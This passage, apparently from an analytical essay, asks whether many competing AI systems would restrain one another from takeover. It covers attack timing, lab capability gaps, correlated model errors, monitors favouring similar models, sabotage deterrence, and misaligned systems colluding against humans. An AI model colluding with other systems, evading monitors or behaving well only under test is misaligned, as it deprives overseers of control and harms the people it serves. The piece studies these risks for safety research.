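- There is only one round.
- Neither system knows what the other has decided to do.
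- The systems cannot avoid a conflict by bargaining.

Later versions of the model drop the first four. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend excluding bargaining by arguing that a leader could accept a rival's concessions and attack anyway. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects similar problems with commitments between AI systems and people.

The all-or-nothing rule for attacks is harder to accept. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss, imagined two projects six months apart. Each needs nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that drives most of its own improvement, and then only three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader gets there in month 12, when the follower's AI is still three months from driving most of its own improvement. The lag is still six months, but the gap in ability has become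 enormous. That gap doesn't matter in the simple model, where an attacker's strength doesn't affect its chances. It probably would matter in practice, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of takeoff matters again once relative strength helps decide who wins.

Once a leader can choose whether to attack, it will do so if the expected value of attacking is higher than the value of leaving its rival alone. For example, if victory is worth 100, peace 40 and a failed attack 20, attacking is worthwhile when the leader thinks its chance of success is above 25 per cent. If retaliation or the loss of trade lowers the value of failure to −100, the leader needs to be more than 70 per cent sure. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that attackers will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. These values are only illustrative, and what a particular AI system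 would lose by failing depends on its aims, which its makers may have misjudged.

The most powerful AI system has more reason to hold back if it isn't sure it is ahead, because time spent preparing an attack leaves it exposed if another system strikes first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest giving AI systems less information about one another's abilities and about which one is ahead. But a balance of power requires the other systems to notice a leader, and the same secrecy can stop them from doing so.

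Adding more systems should also favour defence. An attacker that wants to end up alone has to beat every rival in time, and it must divide its resources between them. If its chance against each of four rivals were 24 per cent and the contests were independent, it would defeat all of them about 0.3 per cent of the time. The contests would not be independent, however, since a fast attacker is fast against everyone and one method may work on several similar systems.

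Experiments with present-day AI give this part of the theory mixed support at best. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) had four large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, play a strategic game that could end in war. War broke out in 52 of the 80 basic games and in 65 of the 80 games with more actors. When the models could communicate, only 42.5 per cent of games ended in war, but when they knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, all of them did. These results don't strictly contradict the theoretical model, because a war that nobody wins leaves several systems standing, but they do count against the idea that a crowd of systems will prefer to stay behind their defences. One model, GPT-5, went to war in 96.3 per cent of its games, so the outcome may depend a good deal on which systems are in the crowd.

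### How far apart the leading systems are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into a capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models took the lead from February 2024 to June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks and never for as long as 100 days.

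Counting changes of leader by model overstates how often the lead passed between companies, and so makes the competition look closer than it was. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and lost it 96 days later to o1, another OpenAI model, which kept it for 98 days, so OpenAI was ahead for at least 194 days. However, Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. Some of the leads were therefore never clear, which suggests closer competition.

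The gap between the top two companies was small in the first half of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23 with a score of 161.3, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 47 days later with a score of 161.0. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second in a separate index, and Meta was the third-ranked laboratory.

A lead of 47 days is tiny by the standards of states, but if an AI system could finish an attack in a week, a rival 47 days behind would not have completed takeoff when the attack came. For that lag to be safe, an attack would have to take at least 47 days longer than a defence. The index is also only a rough guide to the lag in the model, which is the time between the arrivals of systems able to disable one another. Two companies could have equal test scores while only one had found the method that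 makes such an attack possible.

Models that anyone can download are further behind. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average gap of 8 index points since January. The four-month lag is up from about three months in the same organisation's October 2025 analysis. It may have been longer by mid-June, when the downloadable GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released seven months earlier, though the margins of error are wide. If freely available models are to help everyone defend themselves, the defences need to work against an attacker whose model is several months ahead.

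All these dates refer to models that companies have released or announced, but a misaligned system could become dangerous while it is still inside the laboratory. The public can also learn about a model's abilities after others have started using it. When Anthropic announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, selected partners had already been using it to find and fix bugs, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's data includes an early version of the model and an unreleased mathematics system from Google, both without scores.

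Unreleased models make the true lag longer than the public one only if the leader holds its models back longer than its rivals do. If every company waits three months before releasing a model, the gap between their internal models is the same as the gap between their public ones. But if the leader waits four months and its rival waits one, a public gap of seven weeks means a real gap of about four and a half months. Companies worried about a dangerous model have a good reason to wait longer, so a cautious leader can be further ahead than its public models suggest.

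With more developers, the lag between one and the next would probably be shorter. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list adding developers as a way to keep several systems in existence, but concede that it may not make people safer overall. More projects make it harder to agree never to build power-seeking systems, and to find and disable any that somebody builds anyway.

### Whether AI research by AI would widen the gaps

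A company whose AI can do AI research might pull away from its competitors, because each model would help to build the next. Suppose two companies are 50 days apart and the leader builds a model that doubles its pace of research. By the time the follower has an equivalent model, the leader has done research that would previously have taken it 100 days. From then on they move equally fast. The follower is still 50 days behind, but the distance in ability has doubled. If the follower cannot build an equivalent model, the distance grows every day.

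In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) nevertheless thinks that several competing systems are more likely than one. He argues that extra intelligence brings less than proportionate returns, that physical limits slow the expansion of hardware, and that competitors are close together. The index supports the last point so far, but it mostly covers a period in which people led the research, so it provides little evidence of how the gaps would behave after that changed.

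A simulation in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) gives some support to his point about hardware. The simulated agents searched for ways to become more capable and had to test their ideas. Even the best possible agent needed 902 units of time when the tests were physical experiments, compared with 9.4 when they were digital. In the easiest setting, a superintelligent agent finished only about twice as fast as a basic one, because there were few bad ideas for the basic agent to waste time on. The simulation assumed that each physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one, so the difference between physical and digital work largely follows from that assumption. The simulation still helps show where a leader could get far ahead. A leader might find better training methods very quickly, but rivals would have time to respond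 while it built new chip factories.

A lead in intelligence may also help less in a fight than it seems. To dominate others by outthinking them, a system has to predict what they will do before they can react. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) points out that many prediction problems become exponentially harder as the number of variables grows. If each extra variable doubles the work, a system with 1,000 times as much computing power as its rival can handle only about ten more variables. This is a good reason to doubt that a slight lead would be enough to dominate others in the physical world. The argument is weaker for computer networks, where an attacker might need to find only one mistake in a rival's code.

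### Attacking and defending with equal power

Even systems with equal abilities can endanger one another. If attacks take less time than defences, whichever system attacks first wins. If an attack does irreversible harm, the survivors can punish the attacker but can't repair the damage. The balance between attack and defence therefore matters at least as much as the size of any gap in ability, and it differs greatly between kinds of attack.

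In cyberattacks, the advantage may depend on how much effort both sides put in. Suppose a program has 100 security holes. If the defender fixes one at random and the attacker finds one at random, the attacker gets in 99 per cent of the time. If the defender fixes 90 and the attacker finds ten, the attacker gets in about 67 per cent of the time. If the defender fixes 99 and the attacker still finds ten, that falls to 10 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on earlier research to make the same point, that small investments favour attackers while very large ones may favour defenders.

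AI now seems to be greatly intensifying the search for holes. Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Finding so many holes helps defenders who can fix them promptly but puts everyone else at greater risk, because attackers can also learn from the disclosures where to look. Early access gave Anthropic's partners a head start, which means a shorter defence time in the model, but organisations outside the program had to wait.

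Naam's interviewers report that he regards software defence as structurally dominant in the long term, but thinks slow deployment gives attackers an advantage for now and expects intrusions to get worse in the near term. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, and the example of the 100 holes shows how it could come true. But a balance among AI systems also has to survive the near term. If a system capable of disabling its rivals arrives while most organisations are still installing updates, the eventual superiority of defence will not help them.

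Biological attacks look harder to defend against. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post that compares several fields, rates biology as already "strongly offense dominant", though it describes its ratings as speculative. Pathogens spread by themselves, while a vaccine has to reach people one at a time. Faster vaccine design and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA would help, and AI could contribute to both. But rival AI systems have less motive to help here than against a cyberattack, because a virus that kills people doesn't infect computers. The attack would hurt them mainly to the extent that they needed people to keep them running.

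Physical attacks are probably the easiest kind to detect in advance, at least if the attacker has to build its own weapons, because the work shows up in orders for materials and in electricity use. The forum post also considers attacks that use existing equipment, such as hacking a nuclear reactor's controls. Such an attack could skip most of the visible preparation, so a software weakness could undo much of the protection that slow construction offers.

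The post expresses this problem as a "single domain theorem", which states that if attackers can win in one field that is sufficient for a takeover, defenders lose everything, however well they do elsewhere. This only restates what "sufficient" means, but it explains why a general balance of power can be misleading. Suppose three independent layers of defence each stop 80 per cent of attacks, so that only 0.8 per cent get through all three. If one route to a takeover passes through only one layer, 20 per cent of the attacks that use it will succeed, and a capable attacker will look for that route.

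*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that defensive systems have to obey the law. A rogue system can break into servers and steal money, whereas a private defender may have little right to act beyond its clients' own computers. Police systems would have wider powers, but could act only after a crime and on their own territory. Law-abiding defenders also have advantages, such as public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. These legal limits hold back only aligned defenders. Misaligned ones may be as willing to break the law as the attacker, which removes much of the reason to want them as guards.

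### How much a defender would have to control

In a short forum comment, Michael Thiessen argues that an AI protecting someone's home can't just wait at the door, because an enemy might cut off the electricity or destroy the AI's processor with a laser from far away. To be safe, he argues, it would have to watch and control far more of the world than the home itself, and possibly all of it.

Taken literally, this argument is too strong, since people protect their homes without controlling the power station, and small countries survive next to large ones. Neighbours expect to suffer if they attack, and police and allies deal with many threats early. But these protections work best against attackers whom others can identify and punish, and who can't win everything with one blow. An AI system that could strike from anywhere and destroy its victims at once would escape most of these protections,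 so Thiessen's conclusion seems right for attacks of that sort but exaggerated for the rest.

If each system needs to control a large area to protect itself, their areas will overlap, and the others will see one system's precautions as a bid for dominance. A system that gained control of everything it needed for its defense would come close to ending the multipolar world.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is similarly pessimistic, but for different reasons. He expects good AI systems to fail in many scenarios, partly because attack is easier than defence and partly because people would not trust them enough to let them do what defence requires. He doubts that better cybersecurity or global coordination would be enough. The remaining options he considers are drastic, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building such AI, or relying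 on friendly systems that people could no longer correct.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, notes that a world with advanced AI would probably also be much better at detecting and containing dangerous AI behaviour. Many of the tools for this would not need to be agents with aims of their own. People could use a program that checks code for errors, for example, without trusting it with power. This weakens the assumption that future AI attackers would face only today's defences. Carlsmith still doesn't conclude that having many systems is safe, because several misaligned systems could together disempower humanity just as one could.

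### Sabotage as a way to hold back a leader

If rivals can't defend themselves in time, they might instead slow the leader down before its system is ready. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence between states that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that appeared to be seeking dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on model training and go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this to nuclear deterrence and think the major powers are already in a similar position, because large AI projects are so easy to damage.

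Sabotage lengthens the leader's takeoff but not the follower's, so takeoff length no longer cancels out of the model and the lag shrinks by the length of the delay. In the earlier example, with an attack time of 30 days, a defence time of 20 and a lag of 15, any delay of more than 5 days would save the follower. The threat of sabotage alone might be enough if it persuaded governments not to race ahead.

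A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project would be hard to carry out at the right moment. A nuclear power can see an enemy's missiles in the air, but a saboteur has to act while the AI system is still in training, based on guesses about models that no outsider has tested. If the leading projects are only weeks apart, intelligence services may not know which of them to sabotage. A government that acts too early risks a war over an ordinary commercial product, but waiting for proof may give the system time to copy itself to computers elsewhere. Fear of sabotage would also give every project a reason to hide its progress and spread out its hardware.

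Another limitation is that the arrangement is meant for states, while the closest competitors on the public indexes in 2026 are both American companies. OpenAI has no right to wreck Anthropic's data centres if Anthropic's next model looks dangerous, and a foreign government that attacked them would be attacking the United States. If a company pulled too far ahead of others in its country, its government would be responsible for stopping it, and would first need to know what the company had built.

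## Whether different AI systems would fail in different ways

Rival AI systems of equal strength offer no protection if they all have the same fault. The argument's second premise is that AI systems won't fail together. The five electricity systems did fail together, because their makers had all used the same faulty training data.

Two systems fail independently when learning that one has failed doesn't change the probability that the other will. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If their failures are independent, both fail 1 per cent of the time. If a single cause makes them always fail together, both fail 10 per cent of the time, and the second system adds no safety. Correlation measures where a pair lies between these extremes, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for systems that always fail together. At a correlation of 0.5, both systems fail 5.5 per cent of the time.

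### Norms, errors and aims

People who say that AI systems differ may mean any of three things. Systems can differ in outward norms and style, such as which requests they refuse and how bluntly they talk. They can make different errors, so that one misses a forged invoice that another would catch. They can also have different underlying aims, meaning what they would work towards if they had the power to choose and nobody could correct them.

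AI systems could have different personalities and refuse different requests while sharing an aim that people would reject, just as two accountants can differ in temperament and make different arithmetic mistakes while both stealing from the firm. The differences that are easiest to see are therefore weak evidence that one system would stop another.

Many AI agents would keep a misaligned one in check only if the systems differed somewhat in both their errors and their aims. Differences in errors affect whether the other systems notice a bid for dominance, and differences in aims affect whether they object to it. Researchers have much better evidence about errors than about aims.

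### One aligned system in ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a multipolar world partly because of a thought experiment in which each new highly capable AI system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that the winner is aligned. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned, so some powerful systems will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their preference tentative and accept that long wars between AI systems could kill human bystanders.

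The inference from a 10 per cent chance of misalignment to a tenth of the population being misaligned relies on the law of large numbers. The law works for coin tosses because one toss has no effect on the next. It doesn't work if a single hidden toss decides how every coin lands, and AI systems built from similar data by similar methods may be closer to that case.

If each of 20 systems has a 90 per cent chance of being misaligned, and their alignment is independent, the chance that none is aligned is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If their alignment is perfectly correlated, the chance is 90 per cent, the same as with one system.

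A two-stage lottery can give a value in between. The first stage draws an alignment rate for the whole generation of systems, which represents everything they have in common. The second stage decides independently whether each system is aligned, using that rate as its chance of being aligned. The rate averages 10 per cent but can be much lower or higher. Statisticians call this a beta-binomial model. When the correlation between any two systems is 0.5, the rate is usually close to zero and occasionally close to one, and the chance that none of the 20 systems is aligned is about 69 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate or correlation.

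A single aligned system may not be enough, however. The same model gives the chance of having more of them:

| Correlation between systems | At least 1 of 20 aligned | At least 5 | At least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4% | under 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 15% | 8% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The average number of aligned systems is two in every row. Correlation changes only how they are distributed, so that most worlds have none and a few have many. Independence is extremely valuable if one aligned system can protect people, but it is a disadvantage if protection takes half of the systems, because 20 independent systems will almost never include ten aligned ones.

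So the thought experiment relies heavily on a small minority being able to do a lot. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people would need a critical mass of aligned systems, but add that small states sometimes gain influence by joining coalitions. Two aligned systems out of 20 might have such influence if they controlled the chip factories, but if they were the two weakest, they could probably do little more than raise the alarm.

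Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* similarly argues that each additional human ruler makes it more likely that someone powerful has the right values, but also that someone powerful wants to destroy a great deal. It assumes that the rulers differ from one another about as much as randomly chosen humans do, and warns that a small group who seize power together will probably be much more alike. The warning applies at least as well to AI systems from a handful of companies.

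### How often models make the same mistakes

Measuring the correlation in that table directly would require many separately built systems with known aims. Researchers have instead measured how often existing models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked a wrong answer at random. For the 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

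Models may choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict simply because many exam questions contain one tempting wrong answer that people fall for too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, often an attractive one. Shared errors would still weaken a guard against takeover, whatever their cause, because a trick that tempts every agent would get past all of them.

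Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of them were presumably poor candidates whom any careful firm would reject, so the figure reflects shared good judgement as well as shared error. But an applicant whom the models misjudged could not count on another firm to correct the mistake.

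Two very accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so a measure of similarity has to account for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If two models with that accuracy actually match on 91 per cent, halfway between 82 and 100, they score 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this kind of score to include the probability a model gives to each answer and to count different wrong answers as disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

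Goel and colleagues had AI models mark one another's work. The models gave higher scores to those that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An AI monitoring other AIs might therefore be most lenient towards those whose reasoning is closest to its own.

The models in both studies are now old, but a follow-up from September 2026 points the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. On 400 pairs of answers, each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

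*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. For these three, that is 3 divided by 2.12, or about 1.4.

Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Across all the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small, freely downloadable one lowered the correlation to 0.07. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five of these weaker models raised that to 3.8. But the larger group's majority vote was 91.5 per cent accurate, slightly below the 93.3 per cent for a vote among just GPT, Claude and Grok.

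Some of the correlation among strong models may come from mistakes in the test's answer key. If the key is wrong on 3 per cent of items, excellent judges will all disagree with it on those items, and the researchers will count these disagreements as shared errors. For judges that score 92 per cent and otherwise err independently, that alone would produce a correlation of about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues added wrong labels to the data for ten weaker judges, and the correlation barely changed. But weak judges make so many errors of their own that this result doesn't rule out the problem for strong ones.

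Not every study finds that good models fail together. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found that the deviations of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, were nearly uncorrelated (0.12), while the other eight models had an average correlation of 0.90. So two leading systems can have quite different weaknesses, at least on some tasks.

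It is also unclear how much using a different model family helps. A family is a set of models that one developer builds on a common design. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that handle both images and text and found error correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Together, the 17 were worth fewer than three independent voters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.59 between different models on rough numerical estimates, with no clear difference by family. In a small fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from another family shared as many errors with the model it checked as an auditor from the same family did. Pairing a model that was reluctant to give verdicts with a decisive one worked better. A buyer who wants monitors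 that fail in different ways would do better to measure how much their errors overlap than to choose them by developer.

The Colombian study also shows why it may not be enough for one AI system to spot a problem. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. The group had no way to tell which model was right. It would have the same difficulty if one system noticed a rival secretly buying power plants and all the others judged the purchases normal.

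### Similar answers to open questions

Models also give similar answers when a question has no single correct one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. The average similarity in meaning between different models' answers, as scored by a program, was 71 to 82 per cent. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river.

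Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor task with 15 newer models and found that 80.5 per cent of the answers used a river. They accept that the answers are concentrated but think the similarity scores exaggerate the effect. Any two answers to the same request score fairly high because they share a topic and format. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, scored above 0.8, which the earlier study had treated as a sign of convergence. The earlier study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some effect remains. Neither team compared the models with human writers, who have also described time as a river since antiquity.

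This evidence is mostly about style, so we can infer little from it about whether the systems would restrain one another. Two models might both write about rivers and still have very different goals.

### Why systems from different makers might fail together

Large language models are first trained on text, much of it from the same public internet. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) suggests that this overlap, along with similar training on human feedback and a common basic design, may help explain why GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made similar errors when forecasting 568 events. The correlation of 0.77 he reports between their errors probably overstates how much reasoning the models share. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that surprises everyone pushes all the errors in the same direction, even if the forecasters think independently. Spiro also found that human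 forecasters had leaned the wrong way on the same kinds of question before ChatGPT existed. That comparison covers only five categories, but it suggests that models may pick up common human mistakes from what people write.

Models can take on values in the same way. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied the programs that score a model's answers during training to teach it what people prefer. These programs are built on language models. Those built on Llama leaned towards agency, roughly pursuing one's own goals, and those built on Gemma leaned towards communion, or connection with others, even when the later training was identical. If many developers start from one base model, their models may all inherit its leaning, though the study also shows that different bases can lead to different values.

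The role of training methods is less clear. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes converged more strongly among models trained to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with a common method for teaching preferences, the models' errors became slightly less correlated, so that method alone probably doesn't explain the stronger convergence.

Developers also train models on text written by other models, so a model can learn the mistakes of one built by a rival company. Jiang and colleagues suggest that such text, or shared sources of data, might explain why models from different countries write alike, but they could not confirm this because companies keep their training details secret.

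Shared suppliers could have the same effect. Suppose several laboratories hire one contractor to rate their models' answers, and its staff reward confident answers without checking them. Every customer's model would then learn to give confident answers whether or not they were correct. Outsiders would have trouble predicting this failure because the contractor's name would not appear on the products.

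Even AI systems with nothing in common in their training might all seek power, since it helps with almost any aim. They would then fail in the same way, though for different reasons. They might well fight each other over resources such as power stations, but having different aims would not make any of them safe for people.

### Whether different principles produce different aims

Supporters of a multipolar world can reply that developers are no longer all trying to build the same thing. Companies increasingly train models on written principles, often called a constitution or a model specification, and these differ between companies. Communities could also customise systems to their own norms, as Leibo and his co-authors propose.

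*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that models differ in outward norms. The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values. In one, somebody about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok favoured efficiency.

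However, the five OpenAI models in the study also disagreed sharply with one another on more than 26,000 requests, although OpenAI had trained them all to follow the same specification. For about 10 per cent of the requests that divided them most, AI judges flagged all five answers as breaking or possibly breaking the specification. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to contradictions and vague wording in the specification. Models can therefore disagree without having different principles, and a company's published principles are an unreliable guide to what its models have learned.

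In another experiment, models looked almost identical. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, took 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit and had five American and five Chinese models choose between actions that each stood for a value, such as security or benevolence. The number of times each model chose each value correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models, while the correlation between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. But each person answered only about 110 questions and the models answered thousands, so chance made individuals look more different than they were. The average of the human answers also correlated with the models' answers at 0.99, which suggests that the actions on offer may explain part of the agreement.

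These results are compatible, because models could have much the same priorities overall and still disagree about hard cases. Zhang and colleagues looked for requests that divide models, while Huang and colleagues added up choices over thousands of ordinary problems. Neither experiment tested whether models would disagree about a bid for dominance.

Customisation by communities would probably add variety in norms. But in the work on Llama and Gemma, the base model's leanings survived later training, which gives some reason to doubt that customisation would add much variety at a deeper level.

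### What would show that aims differ

Asking models about their values is a poor test of how they will act. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the values that models professed in a questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values they acted on in the dilemmas. The correlation for people was little better, at 0.41.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) comes closer to measuring aims, because it uses a model's choices to estimate how strongly the model prefers one outcome to another. As models of different types grew larger, their preferences became more alike, and the paper suggests that training data is the main cause. If the same is true of the newest systems, it weakens the premise that different systems would fail in different ways. But a model gives up nothing by choosing between hypothetical outcomes, and it might choose differently if it could bring one about.

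A more convincing test would put systems in situations where misconduct seemed likely to benefit them and unlikely to be discovered. Almost any aim could lead a system to gain power, so researchers would need to watch how it used that power. For example, they could let the five electricity systems operate freely in a simulated grid and see what each one used its surplus for. If one ran more copies of itself and another cut household bills, that would be better evidence that their aims differ than any number of differences in what they refuse to do.

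Researchers could also vary the suspected causes one at a time. They might train some models on the same data with different principles, and others on different data with the same principles, to see which change affects the models' aims. Or, in a secure laboratory, they could plant a known fault in data that several developers share and count how many of the resulting models report the misconduct it causes. A capable system might recognise such a test and behave well until it was over, so a good result would be less informative than a bad one.

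Even a perfect test of aims would leave it uncertain how correlated failures are, because so few developers build the most capable systems. Suppose there are six developers, and all six systems turn out to be aligned. Each developer could have had a good chance of success on its own, or they could all have relied on one method that happened to work this time. The results would be the same in both cases, but in the second case the next generation would be much more likely to fail all at once.

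## Whether misaligned AI systems would oppose one another or combine

The argument's third premise is that if several misaligned AI systems each have different goals and one of them tries to become dominant, the others will oppose it. In the electricity example, this failed because B and C expected A to win and offered to help in return for a share, although they had different aims from A and no reason to care what happened to it. Systems could also combine before any of them was winning, by agreeing to take power from people and divide it. Both are forms of collusion, which is cooperation between AI systems against the interests of the people they are meant to serve.

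Some people hope to exploit misaligned systems' lack of loyalty to one another by making them supervise each other and rewarding any that expose a plot. Each system would then have a reason to betray the rest, and people could stay in charge of machines much cleverer than themselves.

### Why enemies might ally against people

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum post, argues that this plan would fail. Its reasoning goes roughly as follows:

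1. Several misaligned systems, all far more capable than people, hold comparable power, while people still control resources that every one of them wants.
2. The systems would do better by seizing those resources and sharing them than by serving people or fighting each other.
3. They can agree on how to share, and can trust one another to keep the agreement.
4. People can't get into the negotiations on useful terms.

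If all of this is true, the systems would ally against people even though each would prefer to be rid of the others. In a 2022 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also expected twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

Whether a system would gain from joining a plot depends on how well it would do otherwise. Suppose it gets 15 units of whatever it values by working honestly, 50 if a joint plot succeeds and nothing if the plot fails. It then gains from plotting only if the chance of success is above 30 per cent. People could raise that threshold by giving the system more of what it wants for honest work, but this won't help much if the systems are so capable that a plot would almost certainly succeed.

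Trust is the harder part. The post's first answer is that good reasoners should converge on similar methods, because they are all trying to be right about the same world. Each system could then predict the others by examining its own thinking. If it decided to conspire and share the gains fairly, it could infer that the others had decided the same, and they would form a conspiracy without communicating.

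Suppose two supervised systems, A and B, must each choose between plotting and informing. If both plot, each gains 50. If only one informs, it gains 60 and the other gets nothing. If both inform, each gains 20. Informing looks better whatever the other does, since 60 is more than 50 and 20 is more than nothing. The supervisors are counting on this prisoner's dilemma. But if A believes that B will make the same choice as A with probability *m*, then A expects to gain 50*m* from plotting and 60(1 − *m*) + 20*m* from informing, so plotting looks better once *m* exceeds two-thirds.

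*m* would probably not be so high for systems from different makers. Two systems can agree on every fact and still choose differently, because they have different aims and different amounts to lose. The stronger system might gain from betrayal when its partner would not. Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about someone else's. The argument is strongest for near-identical copies, but nobody was relying on those to restrain one another.

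The post calls this answer plausible but unnecessary. It mainly argues that powerful groups that hate each other often still exploit weaker ones, because they communicate with each other much more easily than with the weaker groups. In its example, two rival industrial nations want the land of a pre-industrial tribe, and the tribe's cleverest member offers each nation help against the other. Both see through the scheme, and their envoys meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. At those meetings they discuss trade and borders elsewhere, and each uses the tribe's offer to gain some small advantage. By the time the tribe's go-between returns, the nations have found a better bargain with each other than any the tribe could propose.

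One reader objected that real colonial powers competed constantly, fought one another and cooperated very little, while Native American peoples allied with one side or another. The reader thought these choices mattered, because the Cherokees fared much better than the Pequots or the Susquehannocks. The objection is a good one about the colonisers, whose rivalry shows that easy communication doesn't reliably turn rivals into allies. But the United States still drove most of the Cherokees from their homeland in the 1830s, so even a well-chosen ally may protect a weaker people only for a while.

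The same reader argued, more hopefully, that AI systems partly aligned with people would likely combine first, as the democracies did in the Second World War, because they have something in common while thoroughly misaligned systems share nothing. But that alliance also included Stalin's Soviet Union, so fear of a common enemy held it together at least as much as shared values did. The argument also assumes that alignment has partly worked, so it supports the weak claim but not the strong one.

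### Why rivals usually prefer a deal to a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight when war destroys things they could have shared. There should nearly always be a division both sides prefer to fighting. The same reasoning applies to AI systems, whatever their aims, as long as each wants more resources.

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100, such as control of all the world's data centres. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would do damage worth 10 to each side. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to either side. Any division that gives both of them more than 40 is better for both than war, so A's share could be anything between 40 and 60. The width of this range, 20, is the total damage to the two sides, so more destructive weapons make it wider.

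If A wins with probability *p*, its share in a workable deal lies between

100*p* − 10 and 100*p* + 10

When A has an 80 per cent chance of winning, a deal would give A between 70 and 90 and B at least 10. At 95 per cent, fighting is worth −5 to B, so B would rather surrender everything than fight. A weaker system therefore gets a smaller share, but weakness alone doesn't prevent a deal.

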